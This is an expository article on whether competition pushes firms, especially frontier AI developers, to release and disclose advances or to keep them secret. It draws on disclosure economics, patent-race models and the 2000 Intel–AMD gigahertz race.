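# Does market competition force firms to disclose new capabilities, or does it reward secrecy?

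## The argument that rivals force each other to release

A company that makes a technical advance can sell it, announce it, publish how it works, or keep it to itself. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly by asking what a firm gains by revealing what it knows and what it loses when competitors learn it. In artificial intelligence, the choice now matters to people outside the industry because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and use them internally before anyone else can. Some observers think competition keeps this delay short, because a company that held back an advance would lose sales to a rival. They conclude that whatever the public can buy must be close to the best that exists. Others think competition encourages secrecy once an advance is valuable enough to its owner.

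### Some terms

An AI model is the program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and a *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Developers make a model by *training* it, which means having computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's billions of numerical settings, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) puts the cost of one training run at close to $1 billion. Running the finished model costs far less per question, but it still occupies chips.

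*Release* means making a model available to customers or the public. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, before or instead of release, though definitions vary. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) limits the term to models that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) applies it to any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, even if customers can buy the same model. It uses "unreleased models" for those that outsiders cannot get. Questions about delay concern unreleased models.

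An *independent evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests what a model can do and what harm it might cause. One example is METR, a research nonprofit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release when companies volunteer them.

### Why a developer would sell at once

In June 2026, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of its GPT-5.6 model, after a similar directive had forced its competitor Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Dean Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, objected in an essay that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 26 June. Ball argued that a frontier model costs an enormous sum to train, and that the developer earns back a significant fraction of it in the few months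 after release, while the model is still among the best on sale. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so in his view every week of delay shortens the period in which the developer can recover its costs.

The last step of the argument holds only if the period of premium prices ends on a date the developer does not control. Suppose rivals will match a model six months after its completion, whatever its developer does. A developer that releases the model immediately gets six months of premium prices, while one that waits two months gets only four and loses a third of the premium. If rivals catch up partly by studying the released model, however, waiting also delays their catching up, so the loss is smaller. Training costs matter to this decision because the developer has to pay for the next model too. The money spent on the current model is gone whether or not it is released.

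Decent evidence suggests that rivals catch up fast. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that the leading developers had been on a "treadmill of constant leapfrogging". In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to understate the gap, but even a gap twice as long would give the leaders little time to profit from their lead. When GPT-5.6 reached the public in July, OpenAI listed several tests on which its top version beat Anthropic's Claude Fable, until then the industry leader, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

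Developers also have a financial reason to release quickly. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimated that OpenAI probably failed to recoup the cost of developing GPT-5 during the model's four-month life. Gross profit in those months was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. But the estimate also complicates Ball's argument. If sales do not cover a model's cost, developers must be building it partly to attract investors or to help develop the next model, and a developer can get that help without selling anything.

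*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, most of them from frontier companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers asked whether developers would release a model that could do AI research. In ten of the interviews, the researcher cited financial pressure as a reason to release. "Holding a model back is expensive," said a startup founder, who added that the labs had to raise another $20 billion every year and needed growing revenue to show investors. Four interviewees thought that outside customers, who know their own fields, could get more value from a strong model than its developer could alone. Three doubted that a secret would last, because employees change jobs, spies steal, and other researchers arrive at the same idea independently.

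Ball and Levie were both attacking delays that a government had imposed on products their makers wanted to sell. Ball also had a stake in the matter. Eight days before Willison's post, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported him saying that he was about to join the company. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is an argument about what is lost by delaying a model already meant for the market. It has much less force for a model that its developer would rather use than sell.

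### Why a developer would keep its best model

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Acharya, an independent researcher, start with the case where a developer would rather use a model than sell it. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its owner build the next model sooner. Selling it brings in revenue but gives competitors the same help, which reduces the owner's lead. Delaney and Acharya point to Google, which by 2025 generated more than a quarter of its new code with AI and had its engineers use a coding assistant that it did not offer outside the company. The incentive to keep models in-house grows as they get better at research, and it compounds because the head start from one model goes into building its successor.

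The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also raised the shortage of chips and *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The chip shortage came up in ten interviews. A chip can't run experiments while it is answering customers' questions, and one former frontier-company scientist guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. At that rate, a developer would need to charge very high prices to justify serving the public. Rivals can distill a model once it is released, but a developer can also distill its own model, sell the cheaper copy and keep the original private. A developer can therefore launch products steadily while hiding a large lead.

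Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter essay of July 2026, argues that what a developer should sell depends on the size of its lead. A developer far ahead of everyone should sell access to its model at a high markup. Developers that are level with one another should sell products built on their models, since access itself will fetch little. A developer with a narrow lead, the position in which the essay places OpenAI and Anthropic, might do best to withhold its strongest model and use it to build software that competitors cannot match with older models. Ball treats close rivals as the reason to hurry, whereas this essay treats them as the reason to withhold a model, because they push down the price of access.

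The essay concedes that withholding the best model would probably wreck the revenue developers earn by charging other businesses for metered access, just as they were preparing to sell shares to the public. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disavowed the idea in an interview that week, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." Altman's statement is some evidence of intent, and going back on it would embarrass the company, but it isn't binding and gives no date.

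Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep research-capable models inside the company, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Twelve interviewees mentioned wanting to avoid helping competitors. These forecasts concern models that did not yet exist, and they come from a non-random sample (182 researchers were invited and 25 accepted). Developers' existing practice fits neither argument in its pure form. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Everyone in the dispute accepts that some delay exists, but they disagree about how long it will get as models become more useful to the people who build them.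 The answer depends on whether a month of exclusive use is worth more than a month of sales, a comparison that economists have formalised.

Some people who want early release do not trust rivalry to bring it about. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) proposed a rule barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. This would remove the head start that gives developers a reason to hoard models. Developers may also hold a model back for reasons that have little to do with profit. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that staff at both companies thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to sell.

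### Four delays

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "disclosure". A firm discloses an advance by telling outsiders that it exists, how it works, or what risks it carries. The firm can do this without releasing anything. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

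It helps to measure four delays separately, each starting when the capability first exists. For example, a hypothetical firm might finish a model in month 0, announce it in month 2, brief a regulator in month 4, start selling it in month 5, and never publish the method.

| Delay | What ends it | Length in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | The public learns that the capability exists | 2 months |
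| 2. Use | Outsiders can use it | 5 months |
| 3. Method | Outsiders know how it works | Never ends |
| 4. Oversight | A government or independent evaluator learns of it from the firm | 4 months |

This firm was open if judged by the first delay, because it announced its model within two months, but secretive if judged by the third. Between months 2 and 4, the regulator knows only what is public.

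Ball and Levie are talking about the second delay. Delaney and Acharya worry most about the first and fourth because they fear dangers hidden from the public, policymakers and outside auditors. The researchers in the interview study generally used "internal" for models that a company withheld from the market, which leaves open whether the company had told a government about them. The fourth delay is listed separately because an AI model can do harm before anyone buys it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives theft and misuse by the developer's own staff as examples.

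Rivalry may not push all four delays in the same direction. A firm that needs investors has a reason to announce a capability early, and one that needs revenue has a reason to sell it early. But a firm afraid of imitation will guard its method more closely as its competitors get nearer, so the pressure that speeds up the sale may also delay disclosure of the method. Neither commercial argument gives a firm a reason to brief a regulator.

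Two of these dates need care to establish. Often only the firm knows when a capability first existed, and an AI firm may not know until someone thinks to test for it. The second delay can also have two end dates, because in a *staged release* a developer gives selected users access first and the public later. Both dates count, though AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the limited stage misses most of the benefits of public access.

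### Which cases, and which are missing

Semiconductors, pharmaceuticals, defence contracting, software and frontier AI all offer cases for testing the two arguments. In each field, someone had a reason to hide an advance from competitors or adversaries, and enough records later became public to date both the capability and its release. The cases differ in what the owner could earn by selling. Processor makers raced each other in an open market, while the builders of stealth aircraft had a government customer that wanted secrecy.

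A sample of known cases necessarily leaves out secrets that have never come out. Suppose two firms each made an advance in 2010, and one kept it secret for two years and the other for thirty. Someone looking in 2026 would record the first firm's two-year delay and not know about the second firm's advance. Averages over known cases therefore understate how long secrets last. The problem is worse for frontier AI because its history is so short. A model that a developer finished at the start of 2025 cannot yet show a delay of more than two years.

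Historians and journalists write about long, dramatic secrets and seldom about a product that sat in a laboratory for six weeks, so the famous secrets probably lasted longer than ordinary ones. Known cases can show what allowed a firm to hold back an advance and for how long, but they can't be used to estimate the share of advances that firms hide.

It currently looks hard for AI developers to keep an unreleased model completely secret. Staff talk, as the report by Mills shows, and developers like to boast. But outsiders can know that a model exists without knowing what it can do, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess.

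## What economic theory predicts about revealing or hiding an advance

Outsiders who know that a firm has made something, but not how good it is, have to guess its quality, and the firm takes this into account when deciding what to tell them. Around 1980, economists showed that under certain conditions this guessing leaves the firm no good reason to keep quiet. Much of the later theory is about when those conditions fail.

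### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose investors know that every firm in an industry has a new product whose quality is between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely. Only the firm knows its product's quality. It can prove the figure at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. If every firm kept quiet, investors would value each one at the average, 50. A firm with a product worth 90 would then do better to prove it, and so would every firm above 50. Once those firms speak, investors know that the silent ones are below 50 and value them at 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by speaking, which lowers the average of the silent firms to 12.5. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a firm at 0 has nothing to gain by speaking.

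Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, formalized the argument with a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the amount he sells. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom acknowledged that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in work on warranties.

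Unravelling is the best theoretical reason to expect frontier AI developers to announce their advances quickly, because investors and customers would assume that a quiet developer had fallen behind. But firms in these economic models only have to prove what they have, so unravelling could make an advance public sooner without letting anyone use it sooner.

It also rests on strong conditions. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must be able to check both the data and the claim "I have reported everything I know." In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few observations, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer that picks a dozen test results for a launch announcement is in much the same position.

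Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that everyone knows the firm has something to disclose. Suppose half the firms in the example have not yet tested their product and can't prove it. Investors can't distinguish these firms, worth 50 on average, from tested firms that are hiding low scores. As a result, tested firms with scores below about 41 stay silent, and investors value every silent firm at about 41. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has a similar example, in which a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and says nothing about low quality, and buyers can't hold the silence against him as they otherwise would.

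Outsiders rarely know for certain whether an AI developer has a stronger unreleased model or has run a particular test, so they can't conclude from its silence that it is hiding something. Still, firms in Dye's model hide only below-average news and announce every good result, so the model fits a developer that hides an alarming flaw better than one that hides a breakthrough.

### What it costs to speak

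For a firm to hide good news, telling has to cost it something. The *disclosure cost* is what a firm loses because rivals learn from what it reveals (economists usually call it a proprietary cost). Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the unravelling argument in 1983. A simplified version appears in the teaching slides of Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, written for a course at Stanford. A firm speaks if its quality, minus the cost of speaking, is at least what investors would pay for a silent firm. A firm of quality T that sits exactly on the borderline is indifferent, so with a cost of c:

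T − c = average quality of the firms below T

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the firms below T average T/2, and the equation gives T = 2c. At a disclosure cost of 10, T is 20. A firm at 60 discloses because that leaves it with 50, while silence would leave it with 10. A firm at 15 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with 5, while investors value silent firms at 10. At a cost of 25, half of all firms stay silent. At a cost of 50, no firm discloses, because even the best would be left with 50, which is what investors pay for a silent firm when all firms are silent.

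Unravelling stops because investors know that a fairly good firm might also stay silent to avoid the cost of disclosure. In this model, disclosure never changes the average price, so firms as a group gain nothing from paying that cost, and a firm would be better off if it could commit in advance to never disclosing. Smith adds that society may still gain, because the knowledge a firm loses to its rivals can be useful to them.

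Verrecchia's model assumes a fixed cost of disclosure, so the best firms disclose and the worst stay silent. That assumption is weak for real technology, because a better advance usually teaches rivals more, and its owner may therefore lose more by revealing it. Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, which Smith summarises, includes a competitor or other party that may harm the firm and is more likely to do so after good news. In some outcomes, a firm discloses only middling results, hiding the poor ones from investors and the excellent ones from the competitor. An outsider who relied on such firms' announcements would underestimate the best of them.

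According to Smith, perhaps the most important question about disclosure among competitors is whether good news for a firm is good or bad news for its rivals. If a firm reveals that it has cut its own costs through a private contract, rivals may scale back, so the firm has a strong reason to disclose. If it reveals that customers want far more of a product everyone sells, rivals expand. An AI breakthrough can be both kinds of news at once. A developer that proves it has pulled ahead may discourage a weak competitor while also showing a strong one that the approach works.

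Whether a firm gains from disclosure also depends on how firms compete. In Masako Darrough's 1993 model, two firms decide in advance whether to share what they learn. When they compete by choosing how much to produce, each gains by revealing its costs and loses by revealing what it knows about demand. When they compete on price, both results reverse. Smith concludes that predictions of this kind are very sensitive to assumptions and therefore hard to test.

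Darrough and Stoughton (1990) supports the view that competition can lead to openness. It models an established firm facing a possible newcomer. If the newcomer will probably enter anyway, secrecy does little to help the established firm, so it discloses everything to please investors. It withholds information when the newcomer's decision depends on what it learns. By that reasoning, the leading AI developers lose little by telling each other that progress continues, since all of them are already spending heavily. They would lose more by revealing which idea had worked.

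### Competing with one's own product

A firm may also hold back an advance because it would hurt a product the firm already sells. Kenneth Arrow described this *replacement effect* in 1962. Suppose an established firm earns 60 a year, and a new product would raise its profit to 100. It would gain 40, because the new sales would partly replace the old ones. A newcomer that launched the same product and shared the market might earn 50. The newcomer has no old profit to lose, so it has the stronger reason to launch.

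Richard Gilbert and David Newbery took the opposite view in 1982 by considering what happens to the established firm if it does nothing and the newcomer goes ahead. Suppose its profit would then fall from 60 to 20, whereas going first would raise it to 100. Being first is worth 80 to the established firm but only 50 to the newcomer, so the established firm should be willing to outspend the newcomer. The difference of 30 is the profit that competition would destroy, since one firm alone earns 100 while the two together earn 70. Economists call this motive for going first *pre-emption*.

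The two arguments use the same numbers but make different assumptions about what the firm expects if it waits. If no rival is close, the firm compares 100 with 60 and can take its time. If a rival is certain to arrive, it compares 100 with 20. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the replacement effect can dominate again when nobody knows who will succeed or when, because an established firm keeps earning its old profits while it waits.

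*Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2025), a theoretical paper on races between leaders and followers, attributes Nokia's slow response to the smartphone partly to a fear of destabilising its core products. Apple and the makers of Android phones took the market, and Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. The example shows that rivalry can hurt a firm that waits too long, but Nokia's losses came too late to make it move faster.

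Gilbert and Newbery's model only partly supports the often-cited argument that pre-emption proves competition brings new products to market. In their model, the established firm patents an invention before the newcomer can, and may then leave it unused because the patent alone keeps the newcomer out. The public learns the method from the patent but still can't buy the product. Pre-emption forces a launch only where a patent protects too little and the firm has to win customers to hold its position.

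### Announcing progress during a race

Firms also have to decide whether to reveal partial advances, not just finished products. In *Innovation and Communication*, Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983) studied research firms that want to show outsiders their progress but can do so only through signals that directly help their competitors. An AI start-up trying to raise money faces the same problem, because whatever convinces an investor may also teach a rival and so reduce the value of what the start-up knows.

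Rivals learn where they stand even from an announcement that contains no technical detail. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, modelled two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that has made its first breakthrough can prove it without giving away the technology, as Samsung did with a video of its folding phone. The news discourages a rival that has not yet made its first breakthrough, so it spends less on research, while a rival that has made one learns that the two firms are level and works harder.

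A firm with a breakthrough doesn't know whether its rival is still behind, so its choice to reveal depends on how hard the research is. When breakthroughs take a long time, the rival is probably still behind, and in Kocourek's numerical results the firm reveals at once. When breakthroughs come easily, neither firm ever reveals, because each expects the other to catch up soon. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would like the other to reveal first, and both delay for random lengths of time. Once one firm has revealed, the other keeps its own success secret until the race ends.

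Similar research programmes make an announcement riskier. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a technology leader deciding whether to announce that it has a patent pending. The announcement discourages the follower, who may later infringe the patent, but also encourages it by suggesting that its own project could succeed. When the two projects differ a good deal, the discouragement is stronger and the leader tends to announce. When they are very alike, the encouragement is stronger and the leader says nothing. Angenendt and Ganglmair also found that American firms issued more press releases about patent filings in industries where firms' research overlapped less, using the similarity of firms' products as a stand-in for the similarity of their research. This is evidence for the model, though press releases are a narrow form of disclosure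 and two firms can sell similar products while doing quite different research. The leading AI developers train similar models on similar hardware, so by this account they should hesitate to tell each other which projects have worked.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that a larger prize can lead firms to hide an advance, even though it makes every firm hurry. In their model, two firms race to develop a product, either with an existing technology or by first searching for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to the other, which would speed up both. But the rival also learns from the patent that it has fallen behind, and can then change its plans to strengthen its position in bargaining over the licence.

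The outcome depends on the size of the prize and on *prior-use protection*, a firm's right to keep using a technique it discovered independently even after a rival patents it. With strong protection, firms do no research if the prize is very small, race and share their intermediate discoveries if it is moderate, and hide those discoveries if it is very large. Kim and Poggi assume that the first firm to finish takes the whole prize, but several AI developers sell competing models at once, so the result applies to AI only to the extent that the leader captures most of the reward. *Preemption Games with Private Information* finds that in a race where rivals can't see each other's progress, strengthening patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more.

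Whether a firm discloses an advance can depend on when it succeeds, even if the prize stays the same. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it early discloses the result, which gets it the credit but lets the rival use the result too. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because the rival is close to concluding that the problem has no solution and may soon give up. So the longer a field has struggled with a problem, the weaker its members' silence is as evidence that nobody has solved it.

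A firm may also publish a method to slow a competitor down. *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000) starts from the observation that research firms disclose a surprising amount. Kocourek describes this line of work as treating disclosure as a way to add to the *prior art*, the existing public knowledge against which patent offices judge whether an invention is new. A firm that fears losing the race can publish what it has found, so that its rival must make more progress before it can patent anything. This is one of the few models in which competition makes a firm reveal its method, and the strategy works only if the rival needs a patent.

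### The holding condition

These results can be put together as a comparison that a firm makes each month while it has a finished advance. The rule and the figures below are an illustration devised for this reference, not an established model. Waiting one more month pays if:

own-use value + old-product profits protected + head start denied to rivals > lost sales + (monthly chance that a rival gets there first × value of being first)

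*Own-use value* is what the firm gains that month by keeping the advance for its own work, counting only gains that release would take away. An AI developer can keep using a model after selling it, so its own-use value is mostly the work its chips can do when they aren't serving customers. The protected profits are Arrow's replacement effect. The head start denied to rivals is the extra month they must wait to learn from the product or use it in their own research. On the other side, lost sales are net of the cost of serving customers, and the last term is Gilbert and Newbery's pre-emption, weighted by how likely it is to matter that month.

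Suppose the firm initially gains $20 million from using the capability itself, $10 million from protected profits and $30 million from denying rivals a head start. Sales would bring in $40 million a month, being first is worth $300 million, and a rival has a 5% chance of reaching the same capability in any month.

| Situation | Gain from waiting | Cost of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 | 40 + 5% × 300 = 55 | Wait |
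| Rival's chance rises to 10% | 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 | 40 + 10% × 300 = 70 | Release |
| Own-use value then rises to 60 | 60 + 10 + 30 = 100 | 40 + 10% × 300 = 70 | Wait |

A firm's own-use value can greatly change how long it delays disclosure. Suppose the rival's monthly chance starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point a month. With an own-use value of 20, the firm waits until the chance passes 6.7%, so it holds the advance for two months. With an own-use value of 60, it can wait until the chance reaches 20%, which takes fifteen months. A developer whose models become three times as useful to its own staff might therefore become far more secretive even if its rivals do nothing differently.

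A closer rival affects both sides of the inequality. It raises the chance that the firm comes second, which favours release. But it may also be better placed to exploit whatever the firm reveals, which raises the value of denying it a head start. Suppose, in the second row of the table, that the closer rival would also learn more from the product, so that denying it a head start is worth 50 instead of 30. Waiting is then worth 80 against a cost of 70, and the firm waits. Competition can also push down the price of the product, in which case the firm loses less revenue by waiting. The argument that rivals force each other to release holds only if the higher chance of coming second outweighs these effects. That may well be true, but it depends on amounts that outsiders rarely see.

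The comparison leaves out factors that can affect real decisions, such as leaks by staff, investors' desire to see revenue, and a firm's fear that its product is dangerous. It also covers only the decision to release. The decision to announce still depends on how rivals would react, and the comparison doesn't account for telling a government.

### When a safety warning informs a rival

A developer that publicly reports a danger may also reveal to competitors that its project is advanced. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, November 2026) presents an economic model of a developer that finds verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders, for example by prompting them to patch vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor that believes the warning also learns that the developer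 has probably made progress, and may bring forward its next training run.

In the model, a laboratory knows whether it is advanced, but its rival does not. After a dangerous finding, the laboratory either warns or stays silent. Warning earns it a reward, which includes its own benefit from a safer world and any outside subsidy. But preparing a warning takes resources, and the laboratory loses if the rival speeds up. An advanced laboratory loses more because it has a more valuable lead to protect. The rival speeds up if it thinks the laboratory is likely enough to be advanced.

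This example uses round numbers that are not Ding's. Of the laboratories with a dangerous finding, 60% are advanced (q = 0.6). The rival gains by accelerating if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is above one half (u = 0.5). If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and any other laboratory loses 1 (K_H = 2, K_L = 1). The cost of preparing a warning is spread evenly between 0 and 5 (C = 5). A laboratory warns when its preparation cost is less than the reward minus its expected loss from acceleration.

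If the reward were 2 and the rival never reacted, every laboratory with a preparation cost below 2 would warn, whether advanced or not. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would want to accelerate after every warning. But if it did, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 to gain 2 and have no reason to warn. Only the others would warn, and the rival would waste its effort by accelerating. Since neither response lasts, the rival ends up accelerating after only some warnings, just often enough that exactly half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories. In this example, Ding's formulas give the frequency of acceleration as the reward divided by 4.

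| After a dangerous finding | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 10% | 20% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 15% | 30% |
| All findings that lead to a warning | 12% | 24% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 25% | 50% |

Doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off an acceleration. The share of dangerous findings that lead to a warning and then an acceleration therefore quadruples, from 3% to 12%. A regulator that checked only whether warnings were accurate, or whether they came from the same mix of laboratories as before, would miss this increase. At both reward levels, the advanced laboratories, whose findings matter most, report less often than the others. With the lower reward, a second outcome is also possible, in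 which no laboratory warns because each expects a warning to make its rival accelerate.

This result depends on three assumptions. Advanced laboratories must lose more from a rival's acceleration than other laboratories do. The rival must also have a realistic chance of catching up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, as it does the lagging firm in Kocourek's model, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to report. Finally, a typical dangerous finding must be enough to make the rival accelerate, which in the example means q must exceed u. Otherwise, the rival ignores warnings and advanced laboratories report as readily as the rest.

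The assumption that matters most for AI is that the rival could increase its effort but would keep to its planned pace if it heard nothing. A competitor that is already using all its chips and researchers can't accelerate much. Ding offers one sign that developers have spare capacity. OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But OpenAI was responding to news of progress, not a safety warning, and a single mathematics project is much easier to start than a training run.

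The exact doubling depends on assuming that preparation costs vary evenly and that the rival has a single cut-off for accelerating. Ding shows that under looser assumptions a larger reward still increases both warnings and accelerations, though the share of warnings from advanced laboratories also rises a little. In the model, a warning reveals only the danger, but real announcements may also describe what the system can do, which gives a rival more to react to.

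Ding proves that voluntary public warnings still reduce the overall risk, even allowing for the rival's reaction, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is that it would itself suffer in an accident. Such a laboratory counts the extra accident risk from acceleration among its own losses, so it warns only if the protection outweighs that risk. Outside rewards can undo this result by encouraging laboratories to issue warnings that do more harm than good. Ding finds that a moderate reward can still help when a laboratory has little to lose from an accident, but that beyond a certain size the reward increases the risk.

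In the model, a confidential channel that lets a laboratory tell defenders without telling its rival works better than public warnings alone. In Ding's numerical example, adding the channel cuts the chance that a public warning sets off acceleration from about 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Advanced laboratories use the channel for about a third of their reports. The channel has to be truly private for this to work, and Ding assumes that it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning would.

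## Semiconductors: the gigahertz race and secret manufacturing

Chip makers tend to release new products quickly but keep their manufacturing methods secret, so the industry provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. In March 2000, two companies rushed nearly identical advances to market within days of each other. Yet much of what chip makers know about manufacturing stays inside the factory, and outsiders have to infer it by cutting open finished chips.

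### Two launches, two days apart

A processor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, works in step with an internal clock. The clock in a 1-gigahertz (GHz) processor ticks a billion times a second. At the start of 2000, Intel, the dominant maker of PC processors, was selling a 0.8 GHz Pentium III, and its much smaller rival AMD was selling a 0.85 GHz Athlon. Both wanted to reach 1 GHz first.

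Neither AMD nor Intel had kept its progress quiet. Intel had been showing gigahertz chips in public for over a year, according to a retrospective by the review site Tom's Hardware. At its developer forum in February 2000, it showed finished PCs running at 1 GHz and a 1.5 GHz prototype of its next design. AnandTech (2000) reported that AMD decided to launch soon after seeing the prototype. AMD's 1 GHz Athlon came out on 6 March and Intel's 1 GHz Pentium III on 8 March.

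Diefendorff (2000), in *Athlon Wins Race to 1GHz by Hair*, wrote that Intel had brought its launch forward by several months because of rumours that AMD would announce at the end of March. Diefendorff suspected that neither company would have launched so soon without the other, though it wasn't clear which had pushed the other to act. This is one well-informed trade journalist's judgement, but it is about the most direct evidence available of rivalry shortening a delay.

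The holding condition explains why neither company waited. A chip maker gains almost nothing by keeping a fast processor for its own use. Secrecy would have done little to slow the rival, which had the same capability, and a new chip at the top of the price list took few sales from the cheaper ones below. Being first brought a lot of publicity, and the rival's chip was almost certain to arrive within weeks. There was also no secret to protect. Diefendorff found that the gigahertz chips were apparently the same as the 800 MHz ones, run at a slightly higher voltage.

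### Why buyers compared clock speeds

Shoppers could compare PCs by clock speed without testing them. Performance is harder to judge because it also depends on how much work a processor does per clock cycle and how fast its memory supplies data. In its launch announcement, Intel (2000) reported that raising the Pentium III's clock speed 25%, from 800 MHz to 1 GHz, increased its score by about 15% on one standard test of computing speed and 11% on another.

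The comparison between the two companies' chips was even more misleading. Diefendorff expected the Pentium III to beat the Athlon on virtually every mainstream PC test when both ran at 1 GHz, partly because the Athlon kept frequently used data in a separate memory that ran at a third of the processor's speed. The Athlon also drew almost 60 watts, compared with about 23 for the Pentium III. Few customers needed either chip, since most PC software ran well at 600 MHz. But clock speed had become the market's measure of a processor, and manufacturers pursued it at the expense of other qualities. Intel designed its next processor to do less work per clock cycle so that it could run at a higher clock speed.

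Competition on a single, easily checked number therefore hurried out whatever raised that number, whether or not customers got much from it.

The March launches also differed in supply. AMD promised general availability by the end of the month, at a list price of $1,299. Intel charged $990 but had only limited quantities and did not expect high volume until about the start of July. Diefendorff suggested that Intel may have set the low price to hurt AMD's profits, which would cost Intel little while it had few chips to sell. Rivalry thus led Intel to announce early and sell a few chips early, but most buyers had to wait months longer.

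### The chip that Intel recalled

On 31 July 2000 Intel went further and launched a 1.13 GHz Pentium III, again at $990. Intel (2000) gave it a score of 208 on a test of everyday PC programs, 6% higher than the 1 GHz version's 197. According to MCPmag's *Intel Recalls 113GHz Pentium* (2000), the chip needed a special circuit board, its own cooling unit and an update to its internal software to work properly.

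A reviewer at Tom's Hardware received a sample of Intel's 1.13 GHz Pentium III a few days before its launch and could not get it to run tests reliably on any of four circuit boards. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz* (2000) recounts that the reviewer told Intel and then published the finding. Kyle Bennett of the site HardOCP had the same trouble on the board that Intel supplied with the chip. The reviewers then tried to compile the Linux kernel, a long, calculation-heavy job, on three samples, and all three failed.

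Intel's engineers reproduced the fault, and on 28 August the company stopped shipments and recalled the chip. Only hours earlier, AMD had announced that it was shipping a 1.1 GHz Athlon to ten computer makers (Richtmyer, 2000, *Intel conducts chip recall*). Intel had sold so few of the faulty chips that the recall barely affected its finances. Nathan Brookwood, an industry analyst, told Computerworld New Zealand he thought Intel had developed the chip mainly to say it had the fastest one.

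Here rivalry not only removed a delay but led Intel to sell the chip before it worked. Releasing it also had a benefit unrelated to sales, because independent reviewers could test the chip themselves and found the fault within days.

### Taking a chip apart

Competitors and specialist firms can learn much more from a chip than its speed. They strip off its packaging, photograph the circuits, slice through them and measure the slices under an electron microscope. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes such a teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor designed by China's Huawei and made by SMIC, the country's leading contract chip maker.

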